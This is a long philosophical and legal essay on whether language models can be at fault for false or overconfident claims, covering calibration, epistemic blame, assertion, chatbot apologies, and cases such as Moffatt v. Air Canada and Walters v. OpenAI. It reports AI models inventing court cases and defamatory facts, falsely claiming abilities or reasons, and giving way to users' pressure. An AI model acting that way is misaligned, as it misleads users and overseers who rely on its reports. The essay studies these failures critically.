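E stands for an expected value. The top line measures how firm the wording is, for example by how few hedges it contains. The bottom line measures how well the evidence supports the claim, for example by comparing it with documents retrieved by a search. A value near 1 means the two match. A much higher value indicates overconfidence, and a much lower one indicates excessive timidity.

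DeVilling ran no experiments and offers Φ as a guide for designing training, conceding that nobody yet has a good way to measure evidence support. One suggested stand-in, closeness to the training data, would favor popular myths, since many web pages repeat them. The ratio also doesn't account for how much the wording invites people to rely on a claim. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, a firm claim (0.9) with modest support (0.3) scores 3, and so does a tentative guess (0.03) with almost no support (0.01), though few people would rely on the guess.

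A model's wording can mislead users even when its internal confidence is accurate. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In DeVilling's example, a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", users have no warning that 15 are wrong.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, proposes a wider set of norms for observable behavior, including how systems weigh evidence, rate sources and express confidence. Loi uses words such as "belief" to interpret what models do, without assuming that they have mental states. A policy passes Loi's test if no one who wants inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. Three of the eight principles that result are especially relevant to errors that a model cannot avoid:

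- **Calibration:** a system should neither overstate its certainty nor hedge more than the uncertainty warrants. People whom it misled could reject the first policy, and people who need usable guidance could reject the second.
- **Provenance:** it should distinguish what comes from training, from inference, from the context and from a search.
- **Revisability:** it should change its position for good reasons, but not under social pressure alone.

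ChatGPT's exchange with Earp about Machado's Nobel Prize shows how these principles would work. The provenance principle would have required ChatGPT to tell him that its denial came from training data that might be out of date. The revisability principle would not have required it to give way just because he insisted, but he had also supplied a sentence from the *New York Times*.

Loi's experiments show how to look for faults without settling what a model believes. Loi asked several models to rate short political arguments and varied the organization named as the source. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans, a student group. A civil-rights argument scored 0.742 when attributed to CODEPINK and 0.721 when attributed to College Republicans. A constant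 preference for one group would have produced the same gap both times. Some of the written evaluations suggest that doubts about whether a group would make an argument lowered the argument's score. Loi does not treat the gap alone as proof of a violation, because a speaker's identity is sometimes relevant evidence, and leaves open whether current systems can follow all the norms.

### A parcel that arrives on Tuesday

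In one of DeVilling's examples, a model with no access to tracking data says that a parcel arrives on Tuesday. Suppose the customer ordered on a Thursday and the shop's deliveries are equally likely to take three, four or five working days. The parcel then has a one-in-three chance of arriving on each of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The only evidence in the model's context is the order date and the usual delivery times.

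If 300 customers ordered that day and all received the same reply, about 100 of them would get their parcels on Tuesday. The model would have told those 100 the truth, but with no better grounds than it had for telling the other 200 the same thing. Someone who took Tuesday off work because of the reply had a two-in-three chance of wasting the day, and the reply included no warning of that. Stating the day without qualification also suggests that the model looked up the parcel, which is false even when the parcel arrives on Tuesday.

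The verdict depends on which standard people apply, as the table shows.

| Reply | Information in the context | Parcel arrives | "Assert only what is true" | "Assert only what you have good grounds for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It arrives on Tuesday" | Usual delivery times | Tuesday | Met | Broken |
| "It arrives on Tuesday" | Usual delivery times | Wednesday | Broken | Broken |
| "It arrives on Tuesday" | Tracking data that give Tuesday | Wednesday, because the van broke down | Broken | Met |
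| "It should come between Tuesday and Thursday, but I can't see the tracking data" | Usual delivery times | Wednesday | Met | Met |

Wrenn gives another example of why a good outcome does not justify a bad choice. Kidnappers make Jack choose which of two revolvers they will fire at him. He can see that one has bullets in five of its six chambers and the other in only one. He doesn't know that they have arranged for the first gun to fire its empty chamber and the second to fire its loaded one. Jack ought to choose the gun with one bullet, although it will kill him. If he chose the other, he would survive, but only by luck. DeVilling similarly concludes that training should penalize overconfident replies even when they turn out to be correct.

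Suppose post-training had left the model unable to hedge. On this view, the reply about Tuesday would still break the standard of good grounds. There would also be a next-best thing to do, as with Kerry's library books. Ideally, the model would report what the tracking data show. If it cannot see the data, it ought to say so and give the usual range. If it has already named a day, it ought to withdraw the claim when the customer asks how it knows.

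DeVilling describes a commercial model that did withdraw a claim in October 2024. It had given the exact time in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it apologized and said it should not have given a specific time. Since a prompt was enough to bring out the admission, the model seems to have had the ability to correct itself but not used it.

### Changing the subject

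Many people are rational by ordinary standards, but no one is by Carr's ideal standards. Critics suspect that ideal theorists use "rational" to mean something else. Carr replies that the two standards rank states in the same order and differ only in which human limitations are held fixed. The two statements about Kerry are related in the same way.

The criticism is weaker when the standard is to assert only what one has good grounds for, because people meet that standard every day without superhuman memory or logic, by saying "I don't know" or "It should be here by Thursday". The criticism is stronger when someone faults a model for failing to multiply two eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

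A critic who wants a gentler standard for such cases has to say which limitations should lower it. People usually make allowances for limited memory and computing power, but not for bias, delusion or overconfidence. Carr rejects two explanations for this difference. The first is that the excusable limitations are universal, but she points out that many biases are as universal as forgetting. The second is that people can work on their biases and not on their memory, but memory also improves with practice. She concludes that the line is a matter of convention or context. Applied to models, her argument would mean that someone who makes allowances for how software splits text into tokens, but not for a habit of flat denial, could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere.

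Carr's position creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to compare imperfect systems. She argues that only the top of the ranking is free of convention. Below it, communities settle on rules simple enough for everyone to share, so that people can trust one another's conclusions. If someone went in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares, most people would dismiss the inference as a lucky guess, even though it is valid. They might say the same about a model that gave the right product of two eight-digit numbers without showing any working. So Carr's ideal can establish that two replies both fall short, but deciding which is worse may require conventions about what users can follow and check.

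### The case against epistemic blame

"At fault but not blameworthy" seems to presuppose that people can be blameworthy for a purely epistemic failing, such as believing something on poor evidence. Some philosophers doubt that this kind of blame exists. They start from Pamela Hieronymi's point that being morally blamed is more serious than being told that one sang flat, and argue that no theory of epistemic blame explains what such blame adds to an ordinary negative evaluation.

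Cameron Boult defends the theory that to blame people epistemically is to trust them less because of their failing. For example, someone who learns that a friend believes in homeopathy might reconsider the friend's advice about zinc for colds. The skeptics reply that ordinary evaluation already lowers trust in this way. Sinan Dogramaci argues that calling a belief irrational warns others not to rely on the believer and puts pressure on the believer to improve. People also sensibly lose trust in those who have an excuse, such as a four-year-old, someone who grew up in a cult, or someone whose coffee was drugged, without blaming them.

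Other theories identify epistemic blame with emotions such as anger and resentment, but poor reasoning seldom provokes them. Hardly anyone would resent the philosopher David Lewis for having once believed, as he admitted, that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

Jessica Brown's account of blame allows for cooler reactions. The blamer believes that someone has broken an epistemic norm and wishes that they had not, which disposes the blamer to rebuke them or ask for a justification, for example. The skeptics object that by the same reasoning, disappointment with a friend who never saves for retirement would be a special "prudential blame", which seems implausible. When people do get angry about a false claim, such as a politician's misinformation about election fraud, the harm explains the anger,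 and the blame is moral.

If the skeptics are right, calling an epistemic failing blameless is as misguided as calling it blameworthy. Calling it "excused" does not help, because there was no blame to excuse it from. So it would be a mistake to say that the model with the parcel would have deserved epistemic blame if it could have hedged. But the skeptics do not object to evaluation, so one can still say that the reply lacked good grounds, and that this is a fault for which the question of epistemic blame does not arise. Customers would also have reason to trust the model less about deliveries, whether or not it could have done better.

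One reply to the complaint that demanding standards are too harsh is that people who break them unavoidably are blameless. Defenders of these standards would lose that reply, but Carr and Feldman do not need it. Carr's explanation is about which possibilities are open, and Feldman's is about what a role involves. Feldman had already denied that there are epistemic obligations of the kind he defines by blameworthiness.

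The skeptics' case is inconclusive because it relies heavily on their own impressions of how people react to bad reasoning. It also does not extend to moral blame. A shop assistant who makes up a delivery date and costs a customer a day's pay may well deserve moral blame, but one who read the date from a faulty screen would have an excuse. A model would need such an excuse only if it could deserve moral blame, which many philosophers deny.

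## The view that a language model cannot be at fault and people answer for it

Many philosophers think a language model is not the kind of thing that can be at fault. On this view, blaming or excusing GPT-5.1 for denying Maduro's capture makes no more sense than blaming or excusing a stopped clock. The model's output can be false and can mislead people, but any fault belongs to those who built the model, put it to use or relied on it.

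Sparrow and Flenady (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* a near consensus that machines are not moral agents, though philosophers reach it for different reasons. Deborah Johnson thinks computers lack intentions that come from their own freedom. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms tools and holds that people are fully responsible for the tools they create and use. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Jan Wasserziehr worries that the more people humanize these systems, the easier it becomes for their makers to dodge responsibility.

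### The form of a judgment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models never judge anything.

1. For people, judging is a process in which they take in a situation, reason about it and check how sure they are, while the world and other people push back against their mistakes.
2. A language model only extends text, by giving every token a probability and drawing one.
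3. Nothing in that procedure tests whether a claim is true. True and false continuations come from the same distribution in the same way.
4. So a model's reply has the form of a judgment, but no one has judged.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the second step as a random walk on a graph of tokens, in which a "conclusion" is just the point where the walk stops. Software settings can make each draw more or less random, but none of them selects for truth. The table lists the seven ways they think people and models differ.

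| Stage | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | See and hear a situation, including tone of voice | Receive text |
| Making sense of it | Recognize objects, intentions and threats | Split the text into tokens |
| Using past experience | Remember events and know how objects and minds behave | Use statistical links between words |
| Motivation | Have feelings and goals | Have none, though training adjusts their tendencies |
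| Reasoning | Work with causes and with what might have happened | Rely on correlations |
| Checking | Notice doubt and can withhold judgment | Always have to produce something |
| Weighing what matters | Have values, and pay for their mistakes | Predict likely words, and lose nothing by being wrong |

If the argument is right, ChatGPT's denial of the raid and Gemini's correct answer came from the same process, except that Gemini had search results in its context. Neither model would deserve blame or credit for its answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept this kind of result. They use "epistemia" to mean the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and they think it persists even when the answers are accurate.

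The random-walk description is correct, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. A chess program that chose moves at random, favoring the stronger ones, would also be taking a random walk, and it might calculate a great deal before each move. Drawing the graph with tokens as its points makes the model look simpler than it is, because the probabilities depend on the whole context and not just on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. No model could store a separate list of probabilities for each, so it has to compute them by some general method. The argument depends on this method never keeping track of what is true, and describing the output as a random walk cannot establish that.

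The claim about checking is also too strong. A model always produces some output, but that output can be "I don't know", and some models in LLMLagBench declined nearly every question about events after their training data. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such sentences as wording that carries no signal of confidence. That is a factual claim, and it would be false of a model that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

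### Governed by a norm, or trained for a score

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) bases the case on how companies train models. Sarma distinguishes rules, such as "do not output this word", from norms, such as "do not assert without sufficient evidence". Software can enforce a list of rules, but a norm also covers situations that nobody thought to list.

1. A system is governed by a norm only if it treats some limits as ones that no gain could justify crossing, and can stop when it is about to cross one.
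2. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people rank replies and a second model learns to turn such preferences into a single score. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model's replies score higher.
3. A single score makes every value tradeable. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a false reply that gains 101 points by pleasing the user will win.
4. A system that always pursues the highest score never stops. It only moves to the next-best output.
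5. So a model trained in this way cannot be governed by norms, and is an instrument.

Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot when the instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps steering according to its calculations, while the pilot realizes she must not continue relying on those readings. Sarma argues that the pilot's alarm cannot itself be reasoning. A monitor that reasons would depend on the faculties it is supposed to check, so it would need another monitor, and so on without end.

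In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for example, lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. Sarma thinks ChatGPT produced the confident and helpful text that its training rewarded, and so neither malfunctioned nor lied. In Sarma's view the lawyers made the mistake, because they treated a tool as if it could vouch for facts.

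Sarma's step about tradeable values does not hold in general. Suppose accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can never be worth more than 10. Both values are on one scale, yet a false reply can never outscore an accurate one. Sarma would call this a heavily weighted preference rather than a real limit, but if no possible gain could outweigh accuracy, it is hard to say what a real limit would add. The example counts against Sarma's claim to have a proof, but it does not show that today's models hold any limit firmly, because actual training does not guarantee such weights.

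A larger difficulty is that Sarma infers how a trained model works from how it was trained. A released model computes probabilities from fixed weights and does not calculate a reward. Sarma makes this distinction for humans, saying that natural selection shaped their brains for reproduction but that those brains follow their own logic and can put other things first. A defender of models can say the same about training. Sarma replies that maximization determines everything a model does, but that is the claim a critic would dispute.

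Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test of behavior instead. He distinguishes conforming to a norm, which requires only behavior that fits it, from adhering to it, which requires a commitment. A commitment shows in what a system does when the norm becomes harder or easier to follow. Two vegans may eat the same meals in Berlin, but one of them would eat meat if she were starving on an island and the other would not. Let F(s) be the set of conditions under which a system s no longer does as well as it could. Then s has a stronger commitment than t if

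F(s) ⊊ F(t)

that is, if everything that defeats s also defeats t, and something else defeats t as well. For example, a model that gave up a right answer only when someone pasted in a forged document would be more committed to the truth than one that also gave it up when a user simply insisted.

By this test, models trained to score well can have commitments. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it might apologize and agree, but GPT-4 stuck with 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a limited but genuine commitment to getting arithmetic right. He would also attribute a commitment to a toaster that orders more bread when it runs out. To someone like Sarma, this would suggest that the test measures persistence rather than any grasp of a norm.

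Fleig-Goldstein does not conclude that current models are responsible for what they do. He compares three drivers. One who misses a speed-limit sign because another car is passing dangerously has an excuse, and one who misses it because they are thinking about troubles at work deserves a ticket. One caught drunk several times should lose their license, because they are no longer competent to drive. He likens this third driver to a system that cannot correct an error once someone points it out. His example is an image generator that draws an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologizes, and draws another.

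The argument from "ought implies can" treats a model's inability to correct itself as an excuse, whereas Fleig-Goldstein holds that with enough inability, neither blame nor excuse applies to the model. He says this depends mainly on whether the one who failed could improve. That criterion is incomplete, because he excuses people for forgetting, though they cannot acquire perfect memories either. The demands of the role seem to matter at least as much, since, as he notes, nobody would tolerate a pocket calculator that gave a wrong answer one time in a hundred.

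### Standing behind what one says

Sparrow and Flenady begin with an account of assertion that follows the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says that a wire is pure copper commits herself to accepting that it conducts electricity, denying that it is aluminum, and giving reasons if challenged. She also commits herself to acting accordingly. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without being able to mean it. The child does not grab a favorite toy and flee.

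1. To assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for defending the claim.
2. So only someone who can be held responsible can assert anything.
3. Machines cannot be held responsible.
4. So machines cannot assert anything or give testimony.

Sparrow and Flenady support the premise about machines by arguing that responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do. They say people tell remorse from irritation by faces, voices and movements, and that nothing would count as telling the two apart in something that looks like a filing cabinet. They admit that this is controversial, but point out that the rest of the argument works for anyone who accepts the premise for other reasons.

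Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not told her anything, and it would be pointless to ask how it knows. Sparrow and Flenady think a model's output is like the squawk and becomes usable as testimony only when a person vouches for it. When a shop's chatbot gives Tuesday as the delivery day, the customer is relying on the shop, which vouched for the chatbot by putting it on the website. So if the reply lacks good grounds, the shop, not the model, has broken the standard for assertions, because the model asserted nothing.

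Sparrow and Flenady call the resulting problem the testimony gap. A model's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it, and that person may be unable to check it. "The machine said so" might excuse her, but it cannot justify the claim. If others hold her responsible anyway, they may be blaming her for a claim she never made and could not have checked.

"Worthless" overstates the case, as the parrot shows. A reliable instrument gives people a reason to believe something even when nobody has asserted it, and Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone can form beliefs by watching how well a machine's outputs track the facts. But when nobody vouches for a model, its user has no one who must answer when she asks why she was misled. Their remark that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red, and so may lack the concept "red", no longer holds for machines in general, since driverless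 cars do stop at red lights. The argument depends only on the separate claim that a car could not be answerable for failing to stop.

### Apologies

Chatbots often seem to accept responsibility because they apologize. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer from a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot had no record of this answer in its context, but it said that it was "really sorry", that it understood how frustrating this was, and that it wanted to make things right.

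Magnus and colleagues compare this with the message that a bank plays to callers on hold. At the other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve typical features. In such an apology the person who did the wrong accepts responsibility for it, names the principle that makes it wrong, feels regret, and undertakes not to do it again. An apology can be genuine without having all twelve. But Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology can never be more than the bank's message, for these reasons:

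- Apologizing is something a speaker does, as an umpire does something by calling a play. Even a system that could state facts might lack the standing to do it.
- An apology expresses the speaker's attitude to its own conduct. A model writes "I" because its training text is full of the word, which does not give it beliefs about itself.
- Apologies repair relationships, and for that the one apologizing has to be able to plan and to change. Many chatbots carry nothing over to the next conversation, and a better performance later would not show that the apology had expressed a decision.
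- Chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that the point about memory depends on the product. The last point matters most to users, because an apology given regardless of what happened carries no information about whether anything went wrong. Magnus and colleagues allow that a chatbot's apologies could be useful signals, though still not genuine apologies, if it apologized more for graver mistakes and refused to apologize when it had made none.

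An empty apology can also come with a useful correction. A Llama model told a user it could not link to its sources because of copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse them. When the user objected, it wrote that its training data did not include web addresses and that it should not have made the claims about copyright. Anyone who thinks the apology meant nothing can still use the retraction if it is true. People can therefore study whether models correct themselves without first deciding whether models can be sorry.

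### Talking with something that cannot speak

The philosopher Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this whole approach makes conversations with chatbots impossible to understand. He argues as follows:

1. People can describe what chatbots do only with words such as "state", "promise" and "apologize".
2. These words bring commitments with them, and the commitments are owed to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend, and not to the public, that this is true.
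3. For many of a chatbot's statements, no person or company has taken on the commitment.
4. So either the chatbot has it, or the chatbot has not said anything and people have no words for what it does.

Löhr prefers to broaden the idea of responsibility so that it covers some chatbots. His main opponents are philosophers such as Philip Nickel, who think that if a chatbot speaks for anyone, it speaks for a person or company. Löhr agrees with them about purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he also imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner over a year. If it wrongly reports that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at 6 p.m., he thinks a complaint to Amazon would be misplaced, because Amazon sold a device that has to learn from its mistakes and it is working as advertised.

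This example depends on a device that keeps changing after the sale. Most current models keep the same weights for all users, so a company can test the system that customers will use, even if it cannot foresee every reply. A company can also owe something for a particular error it could not foresee, just as a restaurant can owe a diner an apology for a bad oyster that no one could have detected.

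Löhr's claim about language is also open to doubt. People say that a satellite navigation system told them to turn left, but they don't think it owes them anything if the road is closed. One explanation, from Fintan Mallory, is that chatbot users engage in a kind of make-believe, as people do when they use Orion's belt to find their way around the night sky without believing in a hunter. Magnus and colleagues accept this explanation for statements, because the pretense directs attention to facts about the world, but reject it for apologies, because there the pretense directs attention only to the imaginary speaker.

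Löhr is right that compensation does not give the owner an explanation. Amazon could refund the price of the device and still be unable to say why dinner was cold. But holding the chatbot responsible as well would not obviously help, because the owner would have to decide how much weight to give any explanation or apology it produced.

### Developers, deployers and users

Even if the model cannot be responsible, there may be no person who is, just as nobody is responsible for a lightning strike. Andreas Matthias (2004) gives the example of an elevator that learns to reduce waiting times and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator learned. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. The people involved seem able to say that they could not have avoided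 the error, which is the same excuse others offer for the model.

Sarma calls the responsibility gap a mirage. Since an instrument can carry no responsibility, all of it stays with people: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting where they use it, and operators for checking the output. This inference is too quick, because a system that carries no responsibility might still cause harm for which no person is responsible either. Sarma's division is more convincing as a list of decisions people made before the error. Nobody at OpenAI chose the words "That didn't happen", but people there did choose how the service would decide whether to search. On the "product defect" reading of the Maduro case, the fault lies in that choice.

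Developers, deployers and users control different things. A developer decides what training rewards, what tests the model has to pass, and what warnings accompany it. A deployer, such as a shop or an airline, decides which questions the chatbot may answer and whether it can look up the facts. A user decides how far to rely on a reply. The lawyers in *Mata* had a professional duty to check their citations and the means to do it, whereas a customer asking about a parcel usually has neither.

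Sarma adds that checking can become a formality. If an employer gives its staff more and more AI output to approve in less and less time, they will start checking the format instead of whether the content is correct. An employee who then approves a false statement may have a good excuse, but the employer who set the quota probably does not.

### The airline's chatbot

Courts have had to assign responsibility while philosophers still disagree about it. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare after traveling. The Canadian law firm Lerners quotes the reply, which told customers to submit a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares"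 in the reply linked to a page, which Moffatt did not open, explaining that the airline did not grant such fares retroactively.

He claimed $880, the difference between the fares as he understood them. Air Canada argued that he had not followed the proper procedure. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal on another of the airline's arguments: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected that argument. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal found the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded him $650.88 in damages.

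Air Canada's argument shows the danger Wasserziehr has in mind, since treating the chatbot as responsible would have left Moffatt with no one to pay him. The tribunal also declined to find the user at fault. According to a summary in the American Bar Association's magazine Business Law Today, a consumer need not check one part of a company's website against another. This fits Sparrow and Flenady's account well, because the airline had vouched for the chatbot by putting it on its site.

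The decision settles less about language models than its fame suggests. The tribunal described the chatbot only as an "automated system" that gives information to visitors, as Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada* notes, and did not find that it was a language model. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as a small step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Other courts also need not follow the decision, because it is a small-claims ruling. Air Canada could easily have avoided the error, since the correct policy was one click away, so the tribunal did not have to decide what a company owes when its chatbot gets something wrong despite every reasonable precaution.

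### Releasing a system that is known to err

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) came closer to that problem. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT made up a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit did not involve Walters. Riehl soon found that the summary was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

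In May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several separate grounds. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had not believed the summary. Walters, a public figure, had not shown that OpenAI knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. He also conceded that he had suffered no loss.

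Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing the system at all, because a careful company would not release to the public something it knew would make up false statements about people. The court replied that this would put OpenAI at fault simply for operating ChatGPT, however much care it took. Negligence depends on what a reasonable publisher in the same position would have done, and Walters had offered no evidence about that. OpenAI had presented undisputed evidence that it tried to reduce such errors.

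The ruling therefore does not establish that releasing an error-prone model can never be negligent. Another plaintiff might point to a precaution that other companies take and the defendant omitted, such as a search before any answer that accuses a named person of a crime. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts. It does not conflict with *Moffatt*, because the facts were different. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and lost money by believing the answer. Riehl asked a general-purpose chatbot about a stranger, after a warning, and did not believe what he read. Both cases were about what a company should have done, and both were decided without having to settle whether the software had judged, asserted or broken a norm.

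### Personal data that a company says it cannot correct

The question of inability comes up more directly under European data-protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors about them corrected. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organization noyb complained to the Austrian data-protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also have suppressed other information about them.

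noyb filed a second complaint in Norway in March 2025, for a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. It mixed this invention with true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and it no longer told the story. noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model, where Holmen could not have them corrected.

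These complaints are accusations and do not establish that OpenAI broke the law, but they show that inability can count differently when the party being judged is a company. OpenAI's problem with the date of birth resembles the model's own, because no one can look up a single fact in the weights and change it as they would in a database. The law asks for "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so a company can argue that retraining a model over one date would be unreasonable. noyb answered that a company that cannot make its system accurate about people should not use it to produce information about them. On that reasoning, OpenAI is like Bradley's student at 8:57, because it cannot do what the rule requires but could have foreseen this before it released the product.

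## The view that a model should be judged by the options it had

A model that lacks the right answer may still be able to decline to answer, hedge, run a search, ask the user for more detail, or concede when shown that it is wrong. People who hold this view judge a model by how it uses these options, so they might fault GPT-5.1 for denying Maduro's capture but not for being unaware of it.

This view applies the principle that ought implies can to each option separately. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek answered when researchers asked them on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Perhaps none of the models could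 have given the correct answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain, but that would excuse only their ignorance, since they could probably still have written "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the letters.

### The best program a machine can run

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) worked out a precise standard of this kind in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. An older standard required a program always to take the best action, which can demand more computation than any machine could finish in time. Russell and Subramanian instead compare a program with the others that the same machine could run. A program ℓ* is "bounded optimal" if none of the others would do better on average:

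ℓ* = argmax V(ℓ, M, E, U), over all programs ℓ that M can run

M is the machine, E is the environment it works in, and U measures how good each outcome is. V is the expected value of U when M runs the program ℓ in E. In one of the paper's examples, the machine sorts mail. A slow program that reads handwriting very accurately may be worse than a quick one that makes more mistakes, because the letters keep coming.

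Kalai and colleagues do not discuss bounded optimality, but one of their examples illustrates it well. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" equally often, and the only right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has to treat them alike. If it writes "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" the rest of the time, its error rate is

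½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

A trigram model that gets half of the endings wrong is bounded optimal for this task, because no trigram model that has to pick one ending can do better. A current model with the same error rate would not be bounded optimal, because it can use the whole sentence.

Bounded optimality is a property of programs, not of single replies. Even the best program for a machine will make some errors, and by this standard those errors don't mean anything is wrong with it. A bad program can also give right answers by luck.

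It is unclear what should count as the machine when the standard is applied to a language model. If the machine is the computer hardware, the weights are part of the program, and the standard compares GPT-5.1 with every other model that OpenAI could have trained to run on the same chips, which is a judgment about OpenAI's options. If the machine includes the weights, the standard compares only the replies that those weights can produce, and the judgment is about the model. Carr's observation that verdicts depend on which limitations people hold fixed applies here too. The fourth view requires holding the weights fixed, so its verdict depends on what those weights can do besides give a wrong answer.

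### Why a base model makes up birthdays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, explain why models give wrong answers when they could abstain. Their explanation has one part for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. The resulting model, before any post-training, is called a base model.

For their 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

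One might blame false statements in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model can be expected to make such errors even if every statement in that text is true. They begin with an easier task than writing, which is to sort texts into valid ones and errors. Half of the test texts are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any base model can do this sorting. If E is the set of possible errors and |E| is their number, the sorter accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is

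err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_sort is the share of test texts that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff of 1/|E| and the share of the training source that does.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. Each error in E makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, since all the errors together make up half of it. If the sorter accepts an error, the model must write that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice the error's share of the test. The sorter can also make mistakes by rejecting valid texts. If δ is small, the model writes texts from below the cutoff about as often as its training source contains them. When errors vastly outnumber valid texts, valid texts can make up very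 little of that output, so nearly all of it will be wrong.

A single unknown birthday shows how the terms work. Suppose the only possible texts are the 365 dates on which someone might have been born, and the model, having no information, gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_sort is ½. Nothing lies above the cutoff in the model's output or in the source, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives

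err ≥ 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

A blind guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model puts all its output on one text that makes up only a small part of the training source, so δ is large and the bound is uninformative. But pretraining pushes δ down, because if the two shares differed, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, which is what training optimizes. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, using the word to refer to how often kinds of text occur rather than, as is usual, how often answers are right.

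### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors to expect by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem behind this estimate relies on an idea from Alan Turing, not on an assumption that the model forgets what it has read only once.

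Suppose someone collects 1,000 mentions of birthdays from newspapers, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once in the collection. By Turing's estimate, the next mention has about a 20% chance (200/1,000) of being about someone who is not in the collection. A model trained on the collection cannot work out that person's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. If it still names dates as often as its training text does, it will be wrong about 19.9% of the time (20% × 364/365).

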